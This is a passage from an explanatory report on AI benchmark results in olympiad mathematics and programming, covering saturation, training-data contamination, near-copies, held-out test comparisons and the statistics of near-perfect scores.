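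Unanimous approval did not guarantee a correct proof. On 30 practice problems the system accepted 25 proofs, and the jury gave 23 of them full marks. Another got 6 points because of a small formal slip. The last got zero because it relied on a symmetry that did not exist, even though all three versions of the model had given it top scores every time.

The team also used the practice problems to test whether more attempts are enough. Doubling the first-round attempts of the reward-trained version from 128 to 256 raised the number of accepted proofs from 13 to 14, and the jury's marks for the best proof of each problem from 135 to 139 out of 210. Using about the same number of tokens, 64 attempts by the version trained on worked examples gave 15 accepted proofs and 159 marks. Most likely, the reward-trained version had almost no chance of success on several problems where the other version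 had a reasonable chance. Revision also helped. The full system had accepted proofs for 13 practice problems after the first round and for 23 after the second.

### One attempt at the olympiad in informatics

An experiment from October 2026 suggests how a model scores without any of this. Alarifi and Alam (2026), in *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming*, gave GPT-5.5 three IOI tasks from 2022, 2024 and 2025, each worded in nine ways. The model ran at medium effort, wrote nine programs for each wording and got no feedback. Each program was scored separately under the official rules, so the results show the average score of a single submission.

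GPT-5.5 averaged 67 points out of 100 on the 2022 task, compared with 38 for the average contestant and 77 for the gold medallists. On the other two tasks it averaged 31 and 25 points, below the average contestant, who scored between 36 and 39 on all three. Judged on those two tasks alone, GPT-5.5 would seem worse at programming than an ordinary IOI student, although it scored 98% on the 2026 USA olympiad.

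The students had a large advantage, however, because they could make 50 scored submissions per task. GPT-5.5's results on the 2025 task suggest how much extra attempts help. Its median score with most wordings was about 20 points, but 28 of its 81 programs scored higher. At that rate, the best of four programs would beat 20 points about 82% of the time, even without feedback between attempts.

Alarifi and Alam present the comparison as descriptive and would like to repeat it with feedback and higher effort. They haven't tested GPT-5.5 that way, so their results don't show how much of the shortfall came from the single attempt rather than the model or the choice of tasks. All three tasks were also public before the model's training data ended, which would tend to raise its scores. Models don't always need extra submissions to get full marks, since the two newer models that did so in the Vals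 AI tests also had only one program counted, though they could compile and try out their code first.

### Why totals rise in an S-shape

Scores on a contest benchmark tend to stay low for a while, climb quickly and then level off. A simple example shows why. Suppose a contest has ten problems on five levels of difficulty, with one problem on the lowest level, then two, four, two and one. If a model solves everything below its own level, half of what is on it and nothing above it, models at the five levels score 5%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 95%. Moving up one level adds 30 points in the middle of the scale but only 15 at either end. With the same number of problems on each level, the middle of the curve would be straighter, but it would still flatten at both ends because a score can't go below zero or above the maximum.

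Epoch AI found much the same pattern in real contests when it sorted problems from 2025 into difficulty levels 2 to 9. It based the levels on question order for the AIME and on Chen's hardness ratings for the proof olympiads. The last column of the table uses results from 2026.

| Level | Problems | Language models in 2025 | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–5 | AIME questions 1–13 | Several models above 95% on every level | Full |
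| 6 | AIME questions 14–15 | Best model at 69%, every question solved at least once | Full |
| 7 | Olympiad problems rated 5–15 | Public models solved each at least once, and experimental ones solved all three at the IMO | Full or nearly so |
| 8 | Olympiad problems rated 20–35 | Experimental models solved both at the IMO | Full or nearly so |
| 9 | Olympiad problems rated 40–50 | None solved | Partly solved, probably |

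Models mastered the levels roughly in order, and at each level they could solve a problem occasionally before they could solve it every time. GPT-5, for instance, scored 78% on the harder half of HMMT, a student-run contest that Epoch AI used to supplement the four AIME questions on level 6. It had solved all but one of those 15 problems at least once, and a smaller version of the model had solved the remaining one. At the 2025 IMO, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each produced five complete proofs with only one submission per problem. Epoch AI considered this reliability a bigger advance that year than any new kind of problem-solving.

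Training by reward helps explain the order. It gets no signal from problems the model never solves and the most from those it solves occasionally, so it turns occasional successes into regular ones. A model that regularly solves problems at one level is also more likely to solve some at the next, and training can then reinforce those successes. Searching over many attempts has a similar effect without changing the model, since it lets a system submit a correct proof that the model would find only rarely.

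By 2026 the top levels of competition were largely saturated too. The best systems were at or within about a point of full marks on the AIME, the USA olympiad and the IMO, and GPT-5.5 scored 97% on HMMT in the tests that *Beyond Benchmarks* describes.

Anthropic provides some evidence that success at the IMO is now also regular. According to the system card for Claude Opus 5, its technical report on the model, the model wrote four separate solutions to each of the six 2026 problems, without tools and with at most 256,000 tokens per solution. (One attempt had to be repeated at lower effort because the model ran out of tokens.) A panel of three other models judged all 24 solutions correct, and human experts gave full marks to the one solution per problem that they checked. If every attempt had the same chance of success, that chance would have to be at least 88% for 24 successes in a row to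 happen more than one time in twenty. Nvidia's system used 641 million tokens on the third problem alone, about 2,500 times the limit for one of these solutions, and got only one point, so better training can evidently replace a great deal of searching.

It is harder to establish whether AI systems can now solve level 9 problems, because Chen's ratings stop before the 2026 contests, but the indirect evidence that they can is fairly good. Chen rated at least one problem 40 or higher in every IMO from 2006 to 2024 except 2015, so the 2026 paper probably had one too. The most likely candidate is the third problem, which most of the strong US team failed to solve in full. Google's AlphaProof had already solved a problem rated 40 at the 2024 IMO, though it needed days of computing.

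Some of the hardest problems remained unsolved for longer. In June 2026, *ComBench* (2026) still reported that no model it had tested had solved the tiling problem from the 2025 IMO, which Chen rates at 50. GPT-5.5 had the highest score on the benchmark's 100 olympiad problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, but it reached only 65.4%. A model can therefore score highly on a whole olympiad and still be weaker in one subject.

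But a problem that every model fails can soon become solvable. In August 2025 the MathArena team collected 12 contest problems, called Apex, that none of the leading models it tried could solve. By May 2026 GPT-5.5 scored 80% on them. The earlier models may have been capable of solving a few of the problems and failed through bad luck, but luck alone could hardly explain a rise from zero to 80%. For most of the 12 problems, p must have risen from close to zero in about nine months.

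## Leaked problems, repeated use and age

The 12 Apex problems came from public contests, so their solutions could have entered GPT-5.5's training data in the months before it scored 80% on them. Some of that rise may be memorisation. Scores on a fixed test can rise without a matching gain in ability in three ways. The problems can leak into the training data word for word. Near-copies can also leak in, and these are much harder to find. Finally, developers can adjust their models for years to do well on the test, even if they never train on its questions.

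### Exact copies

Outsiders usually can't search a company's training data, so they look for signs of memorisation in what the model writes. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could complete a problem given only its first part. One problem in MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH, asks for how many positive integers n > 1 the number 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B completed the original question word for word and gave the correct answer, 7. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which is about the same size, made up a different question.

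Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematical version of the Alibaba model, was given the first 60% of each problem and reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of MATH-500. It did the same for six of the 30 questions from AIME 2024 and for none from AIME 2025, which students sat after the model's release. Llama reproduced the rest for 3.8% of MATH-500 and for none of the AIME questions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to more than half of the MATH-500 problems when it saw only the first 60% of the text.

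When given 80% of the text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 57% of the 2024 questions, but also 17% of the 2025 ones, which it can't have memorised. The last words of a contest question are sometimes easy to guess, so giving the model only 60% of the text is a better test of memorisation. Even that test can miss contamination, since a model may have learned the answer to a problem without being able to recite its wording.

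Leaked problems can also mislead researchers about training methods. Several teams had found that Qwen models improved on MATH-500 even when rewards were given at random during training. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced a steady improvement. On MATH-500, the random rewards had apparently just made it easier for the models to retrieve solutions they had already memorised.

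*MathArena* estimated how many points leaked problems added to AIME 2024 scores by comparing each model's score with its score on the 2025 exam. To allow for the difference in difficulty, it used students' results to predict each model's 2024 score, assuming that without a leak the model would match the same percentile of students in both years. Most models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 exam than predicted, and QwQ-32B-Preview, another Alibaba model, scored nearly 60 points higher. The discrepancy was much smaller for HMMT, probably because that contest is less well known and less likely to be in training data.

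For a single model, an excess of 10 points on two 30-question exams could easily be luck, because the standard error of such a difference is about 10 points. Luck is less likely when most models deviate in the same direction. However, all the models answered the same questions, and the method assumes that whatever made one year's exam harder for students made it equally harder for models. The HMMT result gives some reassurance on this point. Contamination probably raised AIME 2024 scores, but the amount is uncertain.

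### Near-copies

Developers try to remove test problems from their training data, usually by searching for matching text. OpenAI's filter for GPT-4, for instance, looked for shared strings of 50 characters. Such a search can't find a problem that someone has reworded.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched Olmo 3's published training data for reworded test problems. They counted a training item as a near-copy if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test item. For example, one test item asks for a program that flattens a list containing other lists, and the training data had a program that did the same job with different code.

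The search covered about 260 gigabytes of text: 1% of the data from the first stage of training and all of the data from later stages. Software converted each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings had similar numbers. For every test problem, the team took closely matching passages and used a language model to identify the near-copies. The search found at least one near-copy for 76% of the test problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of simple Python exercises. Easier Codeforces problems were more likely to have a near-copy.

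The team thinks these figures are too low, because it searched only a sample of the early data and the judging model missed many partial matches. The figures could also be too high. When the team checked 190 pairs by hand, it found that the judge had wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of those that were not near-copies. Each test problem had at least 100 candidate passages, so at that rate it would get five or six false matches, enough to flag almost every problem. The team therefore had a stronger model recheck the flagged pairs, and the 76% depends heavily on how accurate that recheck was.

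Ordinary filters miss most near-copies. Spiesberger and colleagues tested filtering methods, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and the Olmo team, on the pairs they had found, and no single method removed more than 6.5%. All the methods together removed 10.9% of the pairs for Codeforces and 0.6% for MBPP.

Whether a near-copy should count as contamination is debatable. The definition includes training items that pose a more general problem or supply the key idea, and a student who has worked through 20 years of old papers has seen many of those. The higher score is deserved if the practice makes a model better at programming or mathematics in general, but misleading if the model has improved only on that benchmark.

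Spiesberger and colleagues tested this by training Olmo 3 on altered versions of half the items in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles. Its accuracy on MuSR rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, and it rose as much on the other half of the items as on the half that had been altered for training. On a related benchmark, True Detective, its accuracy stayed at about 28%. The improvement seems confined to one style of puzzle, though True Detective may have been too hard for Olmo 3 to show any improvement, since guessing would score about 24%.

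The other two benchmarks gave different results. Near-copies of MBPP exercises raised accuracy on the unpractised half by 7 points. They also raised accuracy on HumanEval, a separate programming benchmark, from 55% to 67%. These gains resemble ordinary learning. Near-copies of ZebraLogic puzzles hardly helped, and one kind lowered the score by more than 8 points.

In a more realistic experiment, the team made four near-copies of each of 125 MuSR items and mixed these 500 into a training set of 10,000 examples. Three models trained on this mixture scored 10 to 11 points higher on the remaining 125 items than the same models trained without the near-copies. However, the team estimated the rate of four near-copies per item in 10,000 examples from MBPP, and had found no natural near-copies of MuSR in Olmo's data. For Olmo, part of the gap arose because training on the clean data lowered its score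 from 57% to 51%. The models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the size of the effect on a leading model is unknown.

### Tuning towards one test

A developer can inflate a score without a copy of any test problem by choosing between versions of a model according to their scores. Suppose there are 20 versions, each with an 80% chance of answering any AIME question correctly. On a year's 30 questions, each version would get 24 right on average, but the best of the 20 would typically get about 28 by luck. A developer who released that version and reported its score would be claiming 93% for a model whose true accuracy is 80%. In practice the effect is smaller, because versions of one model tend to fail on the same questions and careful developers average several runs. But developers also choose training data and methods this way, and they make such choices repeatedly over the life of a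 popular benchmark.

Testing a model on new problems of equal difficulty can reveal this kind of tuning, which searching the training data can't. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Scale AI had people write a new set of 1,205 similar problems, GSM1k, without help from AI. The writers matched the number of steps in GSM8K's solutions, and the team then selected problems so that the answers were similar in size to GSM8K's.

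The new problems seem to have matched the old ones well. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes they solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones, so the new set was if anything slightly easier.

Even so, some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems. Almost every version of Microsoft's Phi models and the French company Mistral's models did worse, while the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google showed little or no drop. Phi-2 lost 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems, so a drop didn't mean that a model could only repeat memorised answers.

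Memorisation explained part of the drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8K problems tended to lose more on the new set, but the correlation was modest (0.36). A Mistral-based model had one of the largest drops even though it assigned the GSM8K problems a fairly low probability. The Llemma models, whose public training data contained a few GSM8K problems, had hardly any drop. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers had collected training data resembling the benchmark or picked the final version of a model by its benchmark score.

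Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop. The company is unlikely to have cleaned the training data for its largest model alone, so the team thinks that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems even if it has memorised some of them. If that is right, leakage distorts the scores of weaker models more than those of models at the top of a saturated benchmark. The study is from 2024 and covers only school arithmetic, so it can't show whether the same is true of olympiad problems.

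### Problems newer than the model

Another check, which Vals AI makes with its olympiad tasks, is to compare a model's scores on problems from before and after the end of its training data. LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, dates its contest problems so that testers can do the same. Contest problems can also get harder over time, but that would lower all models' scores from the same date, whereas a drop caused by leakage starts where each model's own training data ends.

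The most direct evidence against leakage is success on problems that no training set could have contained. The live AI entries at the 2026 IMO, the 2026 olympiad in informatics and the 2025 ICPC finals faced such problems, so exact copies in the training data can't explain their results.

Near-copies of the problems could have helped a little. *MathArena* searched the web and found problems similar to eight of the 30 AIME 2025 questions and one of the HMMT 2025 questions. Most of the eight were among the easier questions, and *MathArena* concluded that the overlap didn't affect the overall results. To get a full score on an IMO paper, a system would need a useful near-copy of every problem it couldn't otherwise solve, including the hardest.

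Results from a few months later are less reassuring. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 100% on the 2026 AIME in a June ranking, but students had taken that exam in February. Unless the model's training data ended before then, it may have included some of the questions. The AIME has been easy for the best models for so long that a leak hardly matters for judging their ability, but it could matter for a weaker model with a surprisingly high score.

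Leakage therefore helps explain why, in early 2025, models did better on AIME 2024 than they should have. It explains little of the best systems' rise from 35 points to the full 42 at the IMO, because the papers were new both times.

### Shared and secret problems

If a developer has access to only some of a benchmark's problems, testers can compare its models' scores on those with their scores on the rest, called the held-out set. This comparison is possible for OpenAI's models on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to most of it, while Epoch AI keeps the rest secret.

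Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, has 48 problems, and OpenAI has 28 of them with their solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved seven of these 28 (25%) and eleven of the 20 held-out problems (55%). If leakage had raised its score, it should have done better on the problems OpenAI has.

Epoch AI does not consider the difference statistically significant. The standard error formula used earlier puts the gap at 2.2 standard errors, slightly above the usual threshold, but it is unreliable for groups this small. Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups, gives about a 7% chance of a split at least this uneven if the model were equally good at both groups of problems. The held-out problems may also happen to be easier.

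On the three lower tiers, the difference went the other way. OpenAI has all 290 problems on these tiers but only 237 of the solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42% of the other 53. This gap is only 1.3 standard errors, so it may well be due to chance, but the data are also compatible with an advantage of up to about 25 points from having the solutions. The comparison makes a large leakage effect on Tier 4 unlikely, but it can't exclude a moderate one on the easier tiers.

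Comparing scores on the shared and secret parts of a benchmark also can't detect every kind of inflation. In the MuSR experiments, training on near-copies of half the items raised scores on both halves equally. If a developer trained a model on many problems resembling the shared part, the model's score on the secret part could rise just as much, leaving no gap between the two scores.

Keeping a problem secret also doesn't remove relevant mathematics from the public literature. According to Epoch AI's preliminary analysis, GPT-5.4 Pro found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the work on a Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint. A mathematician would deserve credit for finding the paper, but it made the problem easier than its author intended.

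### A study of 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues studied which kinds of benchmark stop distinguishing between models. They began with 190 benchmarks that appeared in 61 reports by major AI developers between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept those that were text-based, were in regular use and had up-to-date results, then added others to cover missing types. A group of 23 researchers recorded properties of each of the final 60 benchmarks, such as age, size and whether the test problems were public.

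To measure saturation on a scale from 0 to 1, they used the index

S = exp(−R²)

where R is the gap between the first and fifth models' scores, divided by the standard error of that gap. If the two models tie, R is 0 and S is 1. As the gap grows, S falls quickly towards 0. They call saturation high when S is at least 0.7 and very high from 0.9.

Suppose that the best model scores 98% on a benchmark of 900 items and the fifth scores 95%. The usual standard error of the gap is

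√((0.98 × 0.02 + 0.95 × 0.05)/900)

or about 0.9 percentage points. The three-point gap is then nearly 3.5 standard errors, so S is practically 0 and the benchmark can clearly tell the two models apart. But the study replaces the number of items with its square root, here 30. The standard error becomes 4.7 points, R falls to 0.63, and S is about 0.67, just below the threshold for high saturation. The scores are the same in both calculations, so everything depends on how many items the formula counts.

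Akhtar and colleagues publish the figures for five benchmarks, which makes it possible to repeat the calculation with all the items.

| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth (points) | S in the study | S counting every item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | Below 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | Below 0.001 |
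| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | Below 0.001 |

MATH-500 is saturated by any sensible standard. The top five models all scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, a gap of only 1.4 standard errors even when every item counts, which is too small to separate the first from the fifth. Its low S in the last column shows that the index can fall a long way before a gap becomes statistically significant. LiveCodeBench is harder to classify. The study rates it as highly saturated even though it keeps adding new problems, but the usual formula puts its fifth model nearly three standard errors behind the first.

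The margin should arguably be wider than the usual formula gives, because the formula covers only the chance involved in which items are in the test. Published scores also vary with the wording of the instructions, the settings and the randomness in each run, and developers often report scores from different set-ups. However, the study's square root isn't based on any measurement of this extra noise.

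By the study's index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. That count depends heavily on how the index treats the number of items in a benchmark. Only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same one of the index's five categories when the team used the full number of items, and 23% did when it ignored the number of items. The ranking of benchmarks by saturation was much more stable, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.88. The study is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than about how many are saturated.

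A high index doesn't always mean that models have nearly solved a benchmark, either. The leading models on LiveBench scored only about 79%, which the team describes as stagnation. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, compared the index with the best score on each benchmark. The highly saturated mathematics benchmarks all had nearly perfect top scores, while on most of the writing benchmarks the scores bunched well below the maximum. In mathematics, at least, the top models' scores are mostly bunched because the models solve almost everything.

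The study then looked for properties that predict saturation. In a statistical model that considered them together, age and test size had the most consistent effects. Older benchmarks were more saturated and larger ones less. The number of papers citing a benchmark made no clear difference after allowing for its age. Benchmarks that asked for free-form answers were no less saturated than multiple-choice ones. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.

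The result for size follows partly from how the index is defined. With the same gap between the first and fifth models, a larger benchmark has a smaller standard error, and therefore a larger R and a lower S. It is still useful to know that larger tests separate models better, but this is little evidence about leakage or tuning.

The evidence on age is weaker than the summary suggests. Of the benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9% were highly saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, but the trend was not statistically significant. Age was a consistent predictor only in the combined analysis, where the effects of many properties were separated using just 60 benchmarks.

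Even a strong effect of age would have more than one possible explanation. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't identify the cause, but they favour repeated exposure, in which developers keep adjusting their models to the same test until the scores converge. Another explanation is that older benchmarks were written to challenge weaker models. A test from 2019 would be easier for a model from 2025 than for its predecessors even if no items had leaked and nobody had tuned a model to it.

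The study's finding on secrecy needs the most caution, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. In slides for the ICML conference in June 2026, Akhtar and colleagues listed private test sets among the things that do not prevent saturation. If private benchmarks became saturated as often as the rest, there would still be a 7% chance that none of the four was saturated. So even finding none saturated would not have been statistically significant, and the study could hardly have detected a protective effect if there was one.

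Keeping problems private is also unlikely to prevent saturation altogether. It can stop developers from training on those problems, but models can still learn to solve similar ones. A secret set of AIME-style questions would be as easy for the best models of 2026 as the public papers are, but nobody could attribute a full score to leaked answers.

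## Why the last few percentage points say little

Even when no problem has leaked, a near-perfect score on a short test leaves a lot of uncertainty about a model's ability. Each question on a 30-question AIME benchmark is worth 3.3 percentage points, so two models that score 96.7% and 100% in a single pass differ by one answer.

### What a perfect score rules out

Suppose a model has the same chance p of solving each of n problems, and success on one doesn't affect its chances on the others. It then gets a perfect score with probability pⁿ. Setting that probability to 5% gives the lowest success rate that a perfect score leaves plausible:

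pⁿ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n)

A model that solves 90.5% of AIME problems in the long run would still get all 30 in a set right one time in twenty. A perfect score on the set therefore establishes, with 95% one-sided confidence, a true success rate of at least 90.5%. For the six problems of an IMO paper, the same bound is only 61%.

Unequal difficulty among the problems only makes the bound more cautious, because for any given average success rate, a perfect score is most likely when all the problems are equally hard. The independence assumption matters more, because a model can get similar problems right for the same reason. *MathArena* reports that GPT-5 solved every algebra problem from four 2025 contests but only 81% of the geometry problems. A contest with little geometry would overstate how well such a model does on contest problems in general.

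The usual formula for the standard error is no help with a perfect score, because it gives zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found such zero-width error bars when they applied the formula to real results on the 15-question 2025 AIME II. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the formula for large samples. They also simulated 80,000 sets of test results with known success rates and between 3 and 100 items each. Even with 100 items, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and it did so less often with fewer items.

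Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which dates from 1927. For a perfect score on n questions, the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval simplifies to 1/(1 + 1.96²/n), which gives 80% for 15 questions and 89% for 30. The 89% is slightly lower than the 90.5% given earlier because the Wilson interval is two-sided. Either method takes one line of code, so developers have little excuse for reporting a perfect score without an error bar.

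### Why gaps shrink near the top

A given difference in ability is harder to detect near 100%, because the S-shaped curve of scores against ability flattens there. Chance variation also shrinks, but the gap in scores shrinks faster. On 100 items, the standard error is 5 points for a model that scores 50% and 1.4 points for one that scores 98%.

A model from educational testing, called item response theory, makes the point precise. In its logistic form, a test-taker's chance p of solving an item satisfies

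ln(p/(1 − p)) = a(θ − b)

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is how sharply the item separates the able from the less able. The left-hand side is the logit, the logarithm of the odds of success. A fixed gap in ability therefore multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. If the factor is two, a model with even odds (50%) goes to 2 to 1 (67%), a gain of 17 points. A model with odds of 49 to 1 (98%) goes to 98 to 1 (99%), a gain of one point.

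For a small gap in ability d, the scores differ by about a·d·p(1 − p), while the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing one by the other gives

a·d·√(n·p(1 − p))

so the number of items needed to detect the gap is proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)). (Comparing two models adds a factor of √2 to the error, but it does so at every level.) At 50%, p(1 − p) is 0.25, and at 98% it is 0.0196. It therefore takes about 13 times as many items to separate two models at 98% as at 50%. Statisticians call the quantity a²p(1 − p) the Fisher information of an item. When nearly every answer is correct, one more correct answer tells a tester almost nothing.

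The table compares a model at each level with a second model whose odds of success are twice as high. The last column gives the number of items needed for the gap between their scores to equal 1.96 standard errors, if each model answers each item once and the tester treats the two sets of answers as independent samples.

| First model's score | Standard error on 100 items (points) | Second model's score | Gap (points) | Items needed |
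|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 66.7% | 16.7 | 65 |
| 80% | 4.0 | 88.9% | 8.9 | 126 |
| 90% | 3.0 | 94.7% | 4.7 | 240 |
| 95% | 2.2 | 97.4% | 2.4 | 470 |
| 98% | 1.4 | 99.0% | 1.0 | 1,160 |

Going from 98% to 99% halves the number of errors, which may well be worth having. But on a benchmark of 500 items, such as MATH-500, it means five wrong answers instead of ten. The standard error of that gap is 0.77 points, so the one-point lead is only 1.3 standard errors. Even with 1,160 items, a real gap of this size would pass the significance threshold only about half the time. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 2,400 items, or nearly 80 years of AIME papers.

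Real contests show the same compression. In the *MathArena* tests, GPT-5 scored 95.0% on the 2025 AIME and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 84.2%, a gap of 11 points. On CMIMC, a harder contest run at Carnegie Mellon University, they scored 90.0% and 66.9%, a gap of 23 points. In logits the two gaps were similar, at 1.3 and 1.5. The logistic model fits GLM 4.5's results less well. GLM 4.5 looked nearly equal to GPT-5 on the AIME, where it came second, less than two points behind, but on CMIMC it came twelfth of 22, almost 19 points behind. That gap widened in logits too, so luck or a difference between the two contests must explain part of it.

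### Comparing models on the same items

The calculations so far treat the two models as if they had sat different exams. In practice they usually answer the same questions, and they tend to find the same ones hard. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a paired comparison, which uses the difference between the two models on each item. If their scores have standard errors A and B and correlation r across the items, the standard error of the gap is

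√(A² + B² − 2rAB)

which is smaller than the unpaired figure whenever r is positive. No further testing is necessary, only the item-by-item results.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models. On many benchmarks, when each model answered each question once, the paired standard error of a gap was about the same as the standard error of one model's score. For 98% against 99% on 500 items, pairing would therefore reduce the standard error of the gap from 0.77 points to about 0.63. The lead would grow from 1.3 standard errors to 1.6, which is still below the usual threshold of 1.96.

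Comparing the models item by item helps little, even in the best case. Suppose the stronger model's five errors are all among the weaker model's ten. The models then disagree on just five items, and the stronger one wins all five. If they were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and all five would go the same way one time in 16, which misses the usual standard of one in 20. The models did equally well on the other 495 items, so the ranking depends on five items, and a wrong answer key on one or two of them could change the result.

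On a shorter benchmark, a single question may determine which model ranks higher. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 97% on the 2026 AIME. A model that always failed one question and always solved the other 29 would also score 97%. A rival that could solve that question too would score higher, even if it were no better at anything else.

*MathArena* uses a paired test to work out which ranks a model could plausibly have. For each pair of models, the test randomly swaps their answers to the same question, as if it made no difference which model wrote which. It repeats this many times and counts how often the gap between their scores is as large as the real one. On the 2025 AIME, GPT-5 came first with 95.0%, but its plausible ranks ran from first to ninth. Nine models, with scores from 90.0% to 95.0%, could each have been the best.

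The same project's results are a good defence of small contests. Rankings from the AIME, HMMT and CMIMC correlated above 80% with one another, so one contest predicts fairly well how models will rank on the next. But the AIME scores in that comparison run from 3% to 95%, and models that far apart are easy to rank. After averaging over four contests, with 130 problems in total, four current models could still be first.

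### Running each problem more than once

Testers can average away the variation between a model's own answers, such as the 51-point spread in Nvidia's IOI runs, by running every question several times. They can't do the same for the luck of which questions are on the paper. Miller writes the variance of a score, which is the square of its standard error, as

(V + W/K)/n

where V measures how much the model's chance of success varies from question to question, W is the average variance of a single answer to a given question and K is the number of runs. In his example, the chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Two runs then reduce the variance by a third and four runs by half, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds.

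Four answers to one question are weaker evidence of a model's ability than answers to four different questions. *MathArena* gives GPT-5's AIME score an error bar of ±3.9 points, calculated by treating its 120 answers (four to each of 30 questions) as independent. If GPT-5 had either solved each question every time or failed it every time, there would be only 30 independent results, and the error bar would be ±7.8. The right figure for predicting its score on another year's paper lies somewhere between the two. Claude Opus 5's 24 correct solutions to the six problems of the 2026 IMO may likewise be little better than six results as evidence about olympiad problems in general.

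Wang measured the two kinds of chance separately and found that variation between a model's own answers is usually the larger in paired comparisons, so averaging over repeated runs helps a lot. On HumanEval's 164 items, for example, two models that score around 50% must differ by 11 points for the gap to be statistically significant with one run and no pairing. Pairing or averaging alone reduces this to 8 points, and both together reduce it to between 2 and 4. When a model scores 98%, the test without pairing or averaging needs a gap of about 3 points, so even a perfect score would not be significantly better.

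Even many repeated runs may not settle whether a model that scores 99% on 500 items is better than one that scores 98%. On MATH-500, Wang found that the choice of questions typically contributed less than half as much to the paired error as variation in the models' answers. If that also held for models this close to the maximum, enough runs would bring the standard error below 0.3 points, and a one-point gap would be convincing. But the weaker model may always fail the same ten items, and the stronger one may always fail five of those. Further runs would then only reproduce the same five disagreements.

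Settling a full ranking can take far more runs than testers usually make. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, ran 11 models 80 times on each question from four contests. They then checked how many runs it took for the ranking to match the 80-run ranking and stay that way. Ranking by average score took about 44 runs on HMMT and 27 on BrUMO, a contest run at Brown University. Ranking by pass@k, with k from 2 to 8, took about 70 and 49, and often never settled on the two AIME exams. *MathArena* uses four runs, and found that four-run averages varied little for the four mid-ranking models it checked. The two findings are compatible, because a single close pair is enough to keep a ranking of 11 models changing. Even the 80-run ranking applies only to those questions, and might change with next year's exam.

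Hariri and colleagues suggest declaring no winner as long as the models' intervals overlap. This simple rule is stricter than an ordinary unpaired test. If both scores have the same standard error, it requires a gap about 1.4 times as large. The extra caution seems sensible for leaderboards that report leads of a fraction of a point.

### Choosing informative items

A tester who can't run thousands of items can try to choose better ones. Since an item's information is a²p(1 − p), the most useful items are those the model solves about half the time. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) built a test on this principle in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*. They used the results of 102 language models to estimate the difficulty and sharpness of every item in six benchmarks. Their software then gives a new model one item at a time. After each answer, it updates its estimate of the model's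 ability and picks the item with the most information at that level, which is usually harder after a correct answer and easier after a wrong one.

The team tested this on six models at between 61 and 94 points during their training, for a total of 2,802 combinations of model version and benchmark. To check whether the results applied beyond one benchmark, the team used them to predict each version's rank on another benchmark of the same ability. With ten randomly chosen items and ordinary scoring, the predicted rank was wrong by 20.0 places on average, compared with 10.1 when the method selected the ten items. With 500 items the difference was smaller, at 8.3 places for the method and 9.1 for random selection. The method's scores also fluctuated much less from one version to the next. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the method did better on both measures than random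 selection with fifty times as many items.

In HellaSwag, models pick the likeliest continuation of a short text. Over the last 30% of one model's training, its accuracy on 500 random items stayed about the same, but its estimated ability on 500 selected items kept rising. The benchmark could still measure the improvement, but the easy items had masked it.

Hofmann and colleagues point out that the method gives the same maximum difficulty to every item that none of the earlier models solved. A new model that is stronger than all of them soon reaches those items, and the method can't rank them by difficulty. No selection method can find hard items in a benchmark that has none, which would be true of AIME if the best models solved all 30 questions nearly every time. The models in the study were also fairly small and still in training, so the results are weak evidence about today's leading models.

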